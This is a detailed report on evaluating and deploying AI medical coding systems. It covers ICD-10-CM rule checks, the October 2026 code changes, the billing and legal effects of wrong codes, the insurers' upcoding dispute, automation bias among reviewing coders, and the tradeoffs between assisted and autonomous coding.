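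| Recall on rule-dependent codes | Reference codes, with the rule-dependent ones marked | Required codes that the system left out | Forbidden codes that the system added |
| Expert audit | A qualified coder and the full record | Any breach in the sample | Rare breaches outside the sample |

The seven wrong sets at the start of this section show how the methods differ. An automatic check would catch I11.0 coded with I12.9, and E10.9 coded with E11.9. It could flag N39.0 without an organism code, and coronary artery disease listed before a heart attack, but whether these were errors would depend on the record. It would miss the other three. Recall on rule-dependent codes would be lower because I13.0 and B96.20 are missing. An auditor could catch all seven.

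**Automatic checks.** These need no reference codes, so a hospital can run them on every encounter, including after deployment. A program can read the tabular list and check each pair of codes, as long as it also applies the notes from the parent categories. It can check some rules from the guidelines as well:

- A code may appear only once per encounter (I.B.12).
- A BMI code may not come first (I.B.14).
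- Z00, for a general examination, must come first, except when the hospital combines the records of several encounters on the same day (I.C.21.c.15).

The program should flag most apparent violations for a person to review, since many rules have exceptions. For example, two codes separated by an excludes1 note can be reported together if the conditions are unrelated, but the program cannot determine whether they are.

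A system can also pass by returning very few codes. A list with only I10 breaks no rule about pairs, even if the patient has six other conditions. The hospital should therefore report breaches together with recall. It should also run the checks on its human coders' lists, because their breach rate is the fair comparison for the system's.

Measuring recall on rule-dependent codes is useful for comparing two versions of a system, but it needs a lot of notes. If these codes are as common as they were in Chen and colleagues' test, getting 100 of them would take about 1,800 reference codes, or roughly 200 discharge summaries.

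Pairs of short notes that differ in one phrase take less work to add, and they also test whether a system applies a rule where it shouldn't.

| First note | Right codes | Changed note | Right codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visit: right lower abdominal pain, appendicitis | K37 | "suspected appendicitis" | R10.31 |
| Hypertension, chronic kidney disease stage 4 | I12.9, N18.4 | "kidney disease not related to hypertension" | I10, N18.4 |
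| Hospital stay: haemoglobin 9.8, anaemia | D64.9 | "haemoglobin 9.8" only | No code |

The evaluator should give credit for a pair only if both answers are right. A system that always combines hypertension and kidney disease would get the first note in the second row right and the changed one wrong. Staff can write a few dozen such pairs in a day or two. However, invented notes are shorter and clearer than real ones, so a system that does well on them may still fail to apply the rules to a real record.

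For each breach, an expert auditor should write down the code, the section of the guidelines it violates and the relevant passage in the patient's record. If the auditor cannot name a section, the disagreement is probably only a difference in coding style.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor finds no breach in 20 random encounters, the breach rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 encounters without a breach. The automatic checks can direct some of the auditor's time to suspicious records, but the evaluator has to report results for those records separately from the random sample.

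### What changed on 1 October 2026

The right answers to some test notes change with each October's edition. The current edition's new codes include 33 for pregnancies that continue after the loss of a twin and 17 for poisoning by cycloparaffins, a group of solvents, according to ACDIS. Others split codes that were in use before:

- **Low body weight.** Z68.1 used to cover every adult with a BMI of 19.9 or less. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* lists Z68.18 for 18.4 or less and Z68.19 for 18.5 to 19.9. For a patient whose provider documents underweight at a BMI of 18.2, the right set has changed from R63.6 and Z68.1 to R63.6 and Z68.18.
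- **History of gender transition.** Z87.8901 to Z87.8909 replace Z87.890, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. The new codes distinguish social, medical and surgical transition.

The guidelines themselves changed less. Unbound Medicine lists new notes on diethylstilbestrol, a drug doctors once gave to pregnant women. Code Z91.B is for a patient exposed in the womb, and Z84.A is for a patient with an exposed family member. A model could easily confuse the two codes, since clinical notes for either may mention the patient's mother.

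Other changes mostly make existing rules clearer. The instruction for a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, now lists I1A among the hypertension codes to report with it. A patient with hypertensive urgency and resistant hypertension therefore gets I16.0, I10 and I1A.0, though the separate rule on resistant hypertension already calls for I1A.0 as an additional code.

A general test set will barely reflect these changes, because the 190 new codes are about 0.3% of all billable codes and many are for rare conditions. A hospital should write test notes for the changes that affect its own patients. CMS and NCHS print changes to the guidelines in bold, which makes them easy to find.

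The hospital also has to update its automatic checks by the same date. CMS updated the Medicare Code Editor, the program that screens the codes on Medicare inpatient claims, effective 1 October. Updates can also come mid-year. The guidelines had an April 2026 version, and the current procedure codes end on 31 March 2027, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor.

#### How much an update affects scores

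The best available evidence comes from comparing MDACE with MDACE-2025, which has the same notes but different reference codes. PLM-ICD's recall fell from 0.53 on MDACE to 0.39 on MDACE-2025. Gan and colleagues attribute its weaker result partly to its older training data, but the other scores suggest a different explanation.

| System | Precision, MDACE | Precision, MDACE-2025 | Recall, MDACE | Recall, MDACE-2025 | F1, MDACE | F1, MDACE-2025 |
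|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Code Like Humans, GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

PLM-ICD had the same training and was tested on the same notes both times, so its output should have been about the same. Its precision rose because more of its codes were correct under the newer answer key. Its recall fell mostly because that key is longer, so the drop does not show that the classifier got worse.

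Up-to-date reference material did not prevent the same fall in other systems. Gan and colleagues gave the language-model systems the 2022 guidelines and tabular list for MDACE and the 2025 versions for MDACE-2025. Recall for RAG-Coding with GPT-4.1 still fell by 0.19, more than it did for PLM-ICD. Only the version with GPT-5 raised its F1, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as up-to-date reference material.

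This comparison changed the reference codes and the systems' reference material at the same time, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. To separate them, a hospital can have the same coders code a sample under both editions, as described earlier. It can then run the system on that sample with the old material and again with the new, and score both runs against both sets of codes. If the new material does not improve the score against the new codes, the system is probably relying on what the model learned in training instead.

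The hospital should also check the codes that differ between the two editions separately. If only 10 of 600 codes changed, a system could get all 10 wrong and its recall would fall by less than 0.02.

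## What coding errors do to bills, audits and records

An invalid code mostly makes extra work for a hospital. The insurer's software sends the claim back, and someone in the billing office has to correct and resubmit it. If a code is valid but wrong, the insurer pays the claim, and the code stays in the patient's record and in any dataset that researchers later build from it.

### One diagnosis and the payment for a birth

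American insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay with a single sum, which depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, explain that secondary diagnoses can move a stay into a higher tier, which pays more because such patients should need more care. The top tier is for a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), the middle one for an ordinary complication or comorbidity (CC), and the lowest for neither. Before any adjustments, the payment is:

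payment = weight of the group × the hospital's base rate

Three of Medicare's payment groups, 805 to 807, cover vaginal births without sterilisation or dilation and curettage. D62, anaemia from acute blood loss, counts as a complication or comorbidity (CC). The table uses real groups, but its weights and $10,000 base rate are invented round figures.

| Secondary diagnoses | Group | Weight | Payment |
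|---|---|---|---|
| None that counts | 807 | 0.65 | $6,500 |
| D62 | 806 | 0.80 | $8,000 |
| D62 and another CC | 806 | 0.80 | $8,000 |
| D62 and an MCC | 805 | 1.10 | $11,000 |

If a system wrongly adds D62 to an otherwise uncomplicated birth, the insurer overpays by $1,500, and if it misses a documented D62, the hospital loses the same amount. If the list already has another CC, adding or missing D62 does not change the payment. F1 counts all of these errors equally, so a hospital that wants to know their financial effect should run the system's codes and the reference codes through the program that assigns the groups and compare the payments for each stay.

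Comparing only total revenue would hide errors that cancel out. If a system wrongly adds D62 to ten births and misses it in ten others, the total is correct even though twenty bills are wrong.

Outpatient coding errors affect payment differently, because insurers usually pay for each service by its procedure code and use the diagnosis to judge whether the patient needed it. If the claim for an injection into the left knee lists M17.11, osteoarthritis of the right knee, the insurer may refuse to pay. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for members with certain recorded diagnoses, so one wrong code from a clinic can raise a plan's income for a whole year.

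### The insurers' estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 31 health insurers that cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026 it published an analysis of the insurers' inpatient bills, reported by Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). The insurers paid $942 million more over 2024 and 2025 than they would have if the intensity of care on the bills had stayed at its 2023 level. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that, or 69%. The total is a little under $5 per covered person per year.

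The association attributes the rise to AI tools that scan records for further diagnoses and to ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Its main example is major bowel surgery, where diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and of acidosis (excess acid in the body) by 33% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025. More patients were also diagnosed with anaemia, but blood transfusions did not increase. Luke Chalker of the association concluded that "AI is identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

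Wennberg and colleagues had published a similar analysis in March, for the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. They took commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only the DRGs that have severity tiers. They then compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level:

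added cost = stays × (new share − old share) × (complex price − simple price)

Suppose there are 1,000 stays, the share coded as complex rises from 50% to 55%, and a complex stay is priced $3,000 higher than other stays. The added cost is 1,000 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $150,000. The formula removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts every increase in the complex share as coding intensity, including any caused by sicker patients.

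The March analysis linked $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to AI-enabled coding, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health finance managers. These amounts can't be added to the $942 million because the periods overlap.

#### Anaemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues looked most closely at D62 in maternity stays. They separated the hospitals where the share of maternity stays coded D62 had grown by more than 30% from all the others.

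| Hospitals | D62, spring 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth in D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The code D62 alone added an estimated $22 million in spending. One insurer audited the charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with D62 had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia after childbirth.

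This audit is the strongest evidence in the analysis because a doctor compared the diagnoses with the charts. But the insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the result does not show the error rate elsewhere. Wennberg and colleagues also do not report how many charts the auditors read or which criteria they used.

### Sicker patients, fuller records or AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity*, an August 2026 fact sheet from the American Hospital Association, attributes the rise in coded severity mainly to sicker patients. It cites an ageing population, more chronic disease, and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the harder ones. Its evidence includes a rise of about 5% in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024.

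That index cannot settle the dispute, because it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients and rises whenever hospitals record more secondary diagnoses. The shift to outpatient care is a better argument, since it would raise the share of complex stays even if no hospital changed its coding. But the shift does not easily explain why D62 tripled in one group of hospitals and hardly changed in the rest.

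LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that companies selling the tools insist instead that AI corrects years of under-documentation. HFMA cites a provider-side expert who attributes the increase to more accurate records. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary for billing auditors, adds that staff who review maternity records often find this kind of anaemia, especially after caesareans.

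The figures for D62 partly support this explanation. The high-growth hospitals at first recorded D62 at about half the rate of the others, with one transfusion for every five diagnoses, against one for every seven elsewhere. That is consistent with recording only the more serious cases. About half of their later rise brought them level with the other hospitals. The other half took them well past that rate, and their transfusions fell to one for every ten diagnoses. Incomplete coding in the past explains this second half less well.

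Transfusions are also a crude check on diagnoses, because doctors treat many milder cases with iron, and iron tablets hardly show up on hospital claims. Even in the hospitals where D62 barely grew, transfusions were far rarer than diagnoses. A missing transfusion doesn't show that a diagnosis was wrong, but a large rise in diagnoses with no change in treatment is a good reason to review the charts.

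The link to AI is the weakest part of the insurers' case. Wennberg and colleagues inferred it from timing, hospital surveys and vendor press releases, without comparing hospitals before and after they installed a tool. Their quarterly figures fit the timing poorly. In the tenth of hospitals with the largest growth, the complex share rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 54.2% by the end of 2023 and 59.8% in early 2025. More than half of the rise therefore came in the years they treat as the baseline before significant AI use. They also cite earlier research that found coded severity rising between 2012 and 2019, when human coders did the work.

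They conclude that this tenth of hospitals drove much of the increase. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, chosen to compare the same season, the complex share rose by 9.5 percentage points in those hospitals and by 2.0 points in the rest. If all hospitals were the same size, the rest would account for about two thirds of the total rise.

All sides have a financial interest in whether hospitals are found to be overcharging. Insurers pay less if regulators and employers accept that they are. Wennberg and colleagues quote one vendor that promises hospitals a five-to-one return on its coding software and another that promises $13,000 more per clinician per year. Such returns could come from codes that coders had missed or from codes that the record does not support. A buyer can learn something by counting how often a tool suggests deleting a code that increases payment, because a tool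 that only suggests additions will raise revenue whether or not the coding improves.

Some insurers and providers concede part of each other's case. Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association told reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding there", but she thought it more likely that hospitals were upcoding, or billing for more severity than the patient had (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Insurers and providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agreed that coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025, but Axios reports that good data for that year were still lacking. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) also cites the consultancy PwC, which names AI-assisted documentation among the largest drivers of rising medical costs.

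The $942 million is best read as near the upper limit of what AI added to these inpatient bills, since some of it probably reflects sicker patients, fuller documentation of thin records, and an older trend. The maternity audit shows that unsupported diagnoses also reach claims, on a large scale in at least one hospital system. Separating these causes would require knowing when each hospital started using a tool and having independent reviewers read charts from before and after that date.

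#### How much hospitals undercode

Claims data contain only the codes that were assigned, so finding undercoding requires reading the patient records. When the MDACE coders did this, they found that the hospital had not assigned 31% of the codes they confirmed. This figure does not show how much money hospitals lose today, because many of the added codes would not have changed the payment, and the records are old and cover only intensive care.

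### Legal duties and liability

The HIPAA regulation on code sets, 45 CFR 162.1002, makes ICD-10-CM and its official guidelines the standard for electronic health claims. A hospital therefore cannot excuse a breach of the guidelines as its own coding convention, even if its insurers have never objected.

Wrong claims to federal programmes such as Medicare can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. The penalty is up to three times the government's loss, plus a fixed sum for each claim.

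In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* that liability for a false claim depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed. An honest mistake is therefore not a false claim. But if an internal audit finds that a system keeps adding D62 without support, and the hospital continues to bill Medicare for it, the hospital will struggle to call the later claims honest mistakes. Federal law also requires a provider that identifies a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment to report and return it, normally within 60 days.

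The hospital keeps these duties when it uses software, because it still submits the claim. A vendor could also be liable if it knowingly caused false claims, for instance by tuning a product to return diagnoses it knew the records did not support.

The False Claims Act covers claims for government money, so it does not apply to a bill sent to a private employer's health plan. The consequences of a wrong code on such a bill usually depend on the contract between the hospital and the insurer, although defrauding a private insurer is also a crime.

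There is less official guidance on AI-assisted coding. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a two-page briefing from Congress's auditors, reports that there are few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and that the tools' effect on spending is uncertain. It concludes that policymakers need more information before deciding how much oversight the tools require. The briefing sets no rules, and existing law applies to a code whether a person or a tool proposed it.

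### What auditors check

An auditor can check whether the provider documented a diagnosis and whether the patient's condition met the clinical criteria for it. Under the coding guidelines, the provider's statement is enough to justify the code. The maternity audit checked the clinical criteria, so some of the codes that failed may still have followed the guidelines.

AI can cause either kind of failure. A coding system that infers anaemia from a haemoglobin value breaks the rule against coding from test results, and the documentation check will catch the error. But if an ambient scribe writes "acute blood loss anaemia" into a draft and the doctor signs it without much thought, the code has the required documentation. It will pass every test in the previous sections, and only a comparison with the clinical facts will expose the problem.

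Federal audits of Medicare Advantage have found large overpayments from unsupported diagnosis codes. For its *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 271 member-years at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. In 247 of them (91%), the medical records did not support the diagnosis. The errors in the sample came to $769,195, or about $3,100 each, and the auditors estimated that the insurer was overpaid by at least $7 million for 2018 and 2019. In another audit from the series, HHS OIG reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan agreed to refund $14.5 million.

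The auditors chose diagnoses that they already considered likely to be wrong, so the 91% is not a general error rate. The codes also predate today's language models. But the auditors extrapolated from a sample to all similar cases. If auditors do the same with codes from a language model, a mistake that the model repeats can cost far more than the errors in the few records they open.

Both audited insurers belong to the association that accuses hospitals of upcoding, and the American Hospital Association emphasizes such cases. It cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, and Aetna's agreement in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. These cases make the insurers less credible as critics, but they aren't evidence of whether hospitals' codes are right.

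Insurers also lower payments without an audit. In "downcoding" programmes, software reduces the payment for a claim, often without anyone reading the record, and the hospital has to appeal. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers often reverse these decisions. Some insurers have also started to use AI to find bills they consider unwarranted, according to The Daily Herald's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*. The article quotes the head of the insurer Centene, who complained that some emergency departments suddenly diagnose sepsis in everyone with a fever. A hospital with accurate codes may therefore have to defend them because other hospitals' codes look suspicious. *The AI Arms Race* (Pennic, 2026) reports the Peterson institute's finding that AI has reduced paperwork for individual organisations but not costs for the system as a whole, partly because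 each side now sends the other more paperwork.

### Research data and quality measures

A researcher using claims from the audited hospital system to study anaemia after childbirth would see the recorded rate rise from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the stays had anaemia that met the clinical criteria. Most of the rise would then reflect a change in documentation, and a study that linked it to a new drug or to staffing levels would reach a false conclusion.

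Missed codes distort research in a less visible way. In an invented study, 20% of 1,000 former smokers and 10% of 1,000 people who never smoked develop a disease, so the true risk ratio is 2.0. If a coding system misses the smoking history of half the former smokers, the researcher counts those 500 people as never having smoked. The comparison group then has 1,500 people and 200 cases, a risk of 13.3%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The study underestimates the harm of smoking even though every code in the data is correct.

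Switching to a new coding system can cause a sudden jump in a hospital's statistics. The hospital should record the date and version of each change and pass them on with the data. Developers who train a classifier on the hospital's codes need the same information, because without it the new model would learn the coding system's mistakes as correct answers.

Secondary diagnoses also affect quality measures. One common measure divides a hospital's deaths by the number a statistical model predicts from its patients' ages and illnesses. With 24 deaths and 20 predicted, the ratio is 1.2, which is worse than average. If the hospital records more comorbidities and the predicted number rises to 24, the ratio falls to 1.0, although the number of deaths is the same. A coding system that misses comorbidities therefore makes a hospital look worse than it is.

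The present-on-admission indicator can mislead in the same way. If a coder or a program marks a pneumonia that began in hospital as present on admission, a possible failure of care looks like part of the illness the patient arrived with. Medicare does not pay the higher tier for certain complications that arise in hospital, such as severe pressure ulcers, so marking one of these as present on admission can also raise the payment.

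### Effects on patients

GAO lists patient harm as a possible result of errors in AI-written notes and codes, but gives no cases or rates. It discusses both kinds of tool together, and clinicians read notes but mostly don't read billing codes, so some of that risk comes from wrong notes rather than wrong codes.

A wrong code affects the patient most directly through the bill. A patient who pays a percentage of the hospital's charge will pay more if an unsupported diagnosis raises that charge. In the invented example above, a 20% share of the extra $1,500 is $300. A code can also enter the problem list that later clinicians consult, where a disease noted as "history of" but coded as current may prompt needless tests. A disease-management programme that selects patients by their codes will not invite someone whose diabetes the system missed.

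HIPAA gives patients the right to request corrections to their records, but they first have to notice the error. Few people know what D62 means, and a diagnosis that changed only the hospital's payment group may never appear on anything the patient reads.

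## Deciding how a system may be used

A hospital can use a coding system in four ways, which differ in who settles the codes on the claim.

| Use | Who settles the codes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted coding | A coder, starting from the system's suggestions | The coder accepts wrong suggestions or stops looking for missing codes |
| Second check | A coder, who then looks at the system's objections | Most objections are false alarms |
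| Autonomous coding of narrow visit types | The system for selected visits, coders for the rest | Errors reach the insurer unseen |
| Full autonomy | The system | The same, on long and complicated records too |

Assisted coding and the second check are reasonable places to start, because a person is still responsible for every claim. Autonomous coding of simple outpatient visits can be reasonable if the hospital audits it. No published test supports full autonomy for inpatient stays. The published tests don't include the models of late 2026, which may do much better, so a hospital that wants to code inpatient stays autonomously needs its own evidence.

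### Turning a score into workload

Precision (P) and recall (R) translate directly into work for a reviewer. For every 100 reference codes:

- suggestions to read = 100 × R / P
- wrong suggestions to reject = 100 × R × (1 − P) / P
- codes to find unaided = 100 × (1 − R)

The table applies this to benchmark scores from earlier sections and to results from two Taiwanese hospitals. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the open medical model BioMistral on one hospital's discharge summaries, then tested it at the other without retraining.

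| System and notes | P | R | Suggestions | To reject | To find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Coding with GPT-5, MDACE | 0.46 | 0.66 | 143 | 77 | 34 |
| Code Like Humans with Qwen3 235B, MDACE, 1,000 codes | 0.36 | 0.46 | 128 | 82 | 54 |
| KREL, ACI-Bench, 132 codes | 0.61 | 0.82 | 134 | 52 | 18 |
| BioMistral, home hospital | 0.81 | 0.75 | 93 | 18 | 25 |
| BioMistral, second hospital | 0.69 | 0.59 | 87 | 27 | 41 |

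An MDACE stay has about 11 codes, so a coder using RAG-Coding would read about 16 suggestions per stay, reject 9 and still have to find 4 missing codes. An ACI-Bench visit has about two codes, so KREL's 18 missing codes would affect up to 18 of every 50 visits.

The coder still has to read the whole record to find the codes the tool missed, so the tool can save only the time spent looking codes up. Suppose a lookup takes L seconds, judging a suggestion takes C seconds, and the tool has recall R and precision P. For every 100 codes the records require, the tool saves 100 × R × L seconds of lookups, but checking its suggestions takes 100 × R / P × C seconds. It therefore saves time only if C is less than P × L. For given L and C, precision determines whether the tool saves or loses time, and recall affects only how much.

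If an inpatient case takes 30 minutes, half of it spent reading, and has 11 codes, each lookup takes about 80 seconds. At a precision of 0.46, suggestions save time only if the coder judges each one in under 37 seconds on average. A hospital can measure these times on a few dozen stays before it buys a system.

### Trials with working coders

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues tested Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes per note, with 15 coders in Norway and Sweden (*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, 2025). Each person coded ten long Swedish discharge summaries, averaging 307 words, and ten short ones, averaging 166, and had the tool for only one set.

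| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Long notes, accuracy | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes, median time | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short notes, accuracy | 60% | 70% |

The researchers report that the tool saved 46% of the time spent on long notes, based on an estimated median difference of 123 seconds, and made no significant difference on short ones. The gains in accuracy were not significant for either long or short notes. On long notes, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from 11 percentage points worse with the tool to 20 points better.

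The trial gives weaker evidence than a crossover design normally would, because no coder worked on long notes both with and without the tool. The time saving on long notes therefore comes from comparing two different groups. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine coders who did the long ones by hand were Norwegian, while five of the six who had the tool were Swedish. The mostly Norwegian group was also slower on the short notes, even with the tool. If Easy-ICD saves the same proportion of time on notes of any length, the median times are consistent with a saving of about 27%, with the mostly Norwegian group about 60% slower on both short and long notes.

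Easy-ICD also covers only 415 codes, all for digestive diseases, and 17 of the more than 100 people invited enrolled. Coders working across the whole code set may save less time.

Dai and colleagues ran a larger trial in ordinary hospital work. Ten certified coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks in late 2024, rotating weekly between manual coding and coding with one of three AI models. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, withdrew because they were unwilling to use the AI interface. The ten coders worked significantly faster with each model than by hand.

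The amount of time AI saves coders is uncertain. Coders used it for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so much of the manual coding came early in the trial, and the analysis did not adjust for the week. Coders also worked faster with the weakest model, an older neural network called HAN, even though in the trial it found only 17% of the codes and two thirds of its suggestions were wrong. Such a tool can spare a coder at most about a sixth of the lookups. Practice may explain part of the gain, and so may a less thorough search for codes.

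The researchers conclude that accuracy held up, but they report accuracy scores only for the models, not for the coders' final codes with and without AI. A hospital should not take this trial as evidence that the faster coding was as good as coding without AI.

Chomutare and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese study with a different result. Coders saved little time with a tool, but their median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Assistance probably helps on long records, though whether it improves speed or quality seems to depend on the tool and the setting.

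Some studies often grouped with these did not have anyone use the software. *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (Puts, 2025) describes a Maastricht system that combines a small language model with GPT-4. The system reached an F1 of 0.46 on diagnosis codes in a test on published Spanish case reports. The study gives no information about how coders would use the tool.

*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) compared how software, professional coders and operating surgeons coded 100 operations to remove meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. The codes came from the German procedure catalogue, so the results are weak evidence about diagnosis codes. Professional coders produced a complete and correct list for 94 operations, a customised version of GPT for 83 and the surgeons for 69. The customised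 GPT invented codes or details in 7% of cases and the standard GPT-4o in 15%.

The coders in that study had revised the surgeons' own codes, so their advantage over the surgeons also shows the value of a human second check. Replacing the surgeons' part of the coding would save little. Based on three minutes per operation, the researchers estimated that a department with 1,800 operations a year would save about €5,200 annually.

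### Extra codes or missing codes

Yuan and colleagues consider overcoding better than undercoding because people can delete extra codes more easily than they can spot missing ones. They did not test this. Missing codes are harder to notice, but coders may still leave in wrong codes that are easy to delete.

The best measurements of this come from fields other than medical coding. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

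| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Checking a suggested code against a sentence in the note is easier than reading a mammogram, so coders would probably do better at catching wrong suggestions. But none of the coding trials above reports how often people rejected them.

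Better software doesn't remove the problem, because people rely more heavily on accurate systems and so find it harder to notice the remaining errors, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Attempts to prevent this, including training and prompts to verify, have had little success. Some participants made the software's error even after opening information that contradicted it.

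People can also fail to act because the software did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these failures omission errors. A coder would make this kind of error by treating the suggested list as complete. Longer lists may not help much, since a coder who has just rejected nine suggestions may have less patience for searching the record.

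Whether extra codes are safer therefore depends on how well the reviewers work. RAG-Coding, the generous setting, has a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.66, which gives 77 wrong suggestions and 34 missing codes per 100 reference codes. A hypothetical cautious setting with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50 gives 21 wrong suggestions and 50 missing codes. The table assumes that reviewers keep every correct suggestion and find half of the missing codes.

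| Wrong suggestions that reviewers reject | Errors left, generous setting | Errors left, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21 | 26 |
| 80% | 32 | 29 |
| 50% | 56 | 36 |

The generous setting is better only if reviewers reject more than about 86% of wrong suggestions. This threshold falls to about 71% if they find none of the missing codes.

These figures give equal weight to missing and extra codes, but the two errors have different consequences in billing. Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* that systematic undercoding loses revenue, while systematic overcoding adds legal risk. If a hospital treats an extra code as twice as harmful as a missing one, the generous setting is better only if reviewers reject at least about 93% of wrong suggestions.

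Yuan and colleagues' advice is therefore sound only for a site that has measured its reviewers' performance. Until then, a cautious setting is the better default for codes that can raise a payment. A longer list makes more sense for codes that mainly complete the record, such as allergies and past conditions.

### A second check after the coder

When the system is used as a second check, the coder finishes the list of codes before seeing the system's suggestions, so they cannot influence the first reading. But the findings in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* suggest that an extra safeguard can weaken or replace people's own checking. A hospital should keep auditing the coders' first lists to see whether their quality falls.

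Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, describe such a check at an 820-bed Korean hospital. It uses fixed rules and no language model. Every night, a program compares new diagnoses with laboratory results and other data, and it emails coders a list of doubtful cases in the morning. Over 12 months it screened 67% of eligible stays and flagged 576 cases, of which coders confirmed 50 (8.7%) as errors.

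Of the 82 flags for the present-on-admission indicator, 20 were real errors (24%), compared with only 13 of the 360 flags for diagnoses that the insurer often rejects (3.6%). The coders spent an estimated 1 to 1.5 hours a week on the list, or roughly the same time for each error found. Without the list, the hospital would learn of a rejected diagnosis 9 to 18 months after discharge. The study did not measure how many errors the rules missed, and the coders were judging their own department's work.

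A language model that proposes codes freely would produce far more false alarms than the Korean system. If a coder found 90 of 100 codes, and RAG-Coding then checked the same stays and found 66% of the ten missing codes, the coder would get about 7 useful suggestions among up to 84 new ones. About 8% of the suggestions would be useful, which is close to the Korean figure, but there would be about nine flags per stay. The Korean system flagged 3.4% of the diagnoses and stays it checked.

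A hospital should limit a second check to breaches of the coding rules, the present-on-admission indicator and any group of codes where its own test shows high precision.

### Coding without review

Hospitals already send some claims to insurers without review, mostly for outpatient and emergency visits. In the usual arrangement, eligible visits go straight to billing and coders handle those that need judgement or more information, according to *How autonomous medical coding reduces audit risk* by Nym, a vendor.

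The published results come from vendors and their customers:

- Your Health, an American group that cares mainly for older people, has over a million visits a year. Since October 2025 it has coded 95.5% of encounters without review, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The group puts its coders' earlier accuracy at 96.3% and the software's higher still.
- Solventum advertises automation of up to 86% of visits, with 95% accuracy, at one customer. At another, which uses the product in 12 emergency departments, 63% of visits qualified for automation in March 2026.
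- A developer told GAO that its software was more than 95% accurate at a system of five hospitals, whose emergency departments cut their coding costs by over $1 million a year.

A buyer should ask whether an accuracy figure counts individual codes or whole visits and stays. If 95% of individual codes are right and errors are independent, a visit with two codes has a 90% chance of being entirely right, but a hospital stay with 15 codes has only a 46% chance. The figure also usually covers only the visits the software accepted. These are probably the easier ones, so a fair comparison with human coders would use the same visits. Even a low error rate produces many errors at high volume. At the coders' old error rate of 3.7%, if that rate is per visit, Your Health's roughly 955,000 unreviewed visits would include about 35,000 with an error each year.

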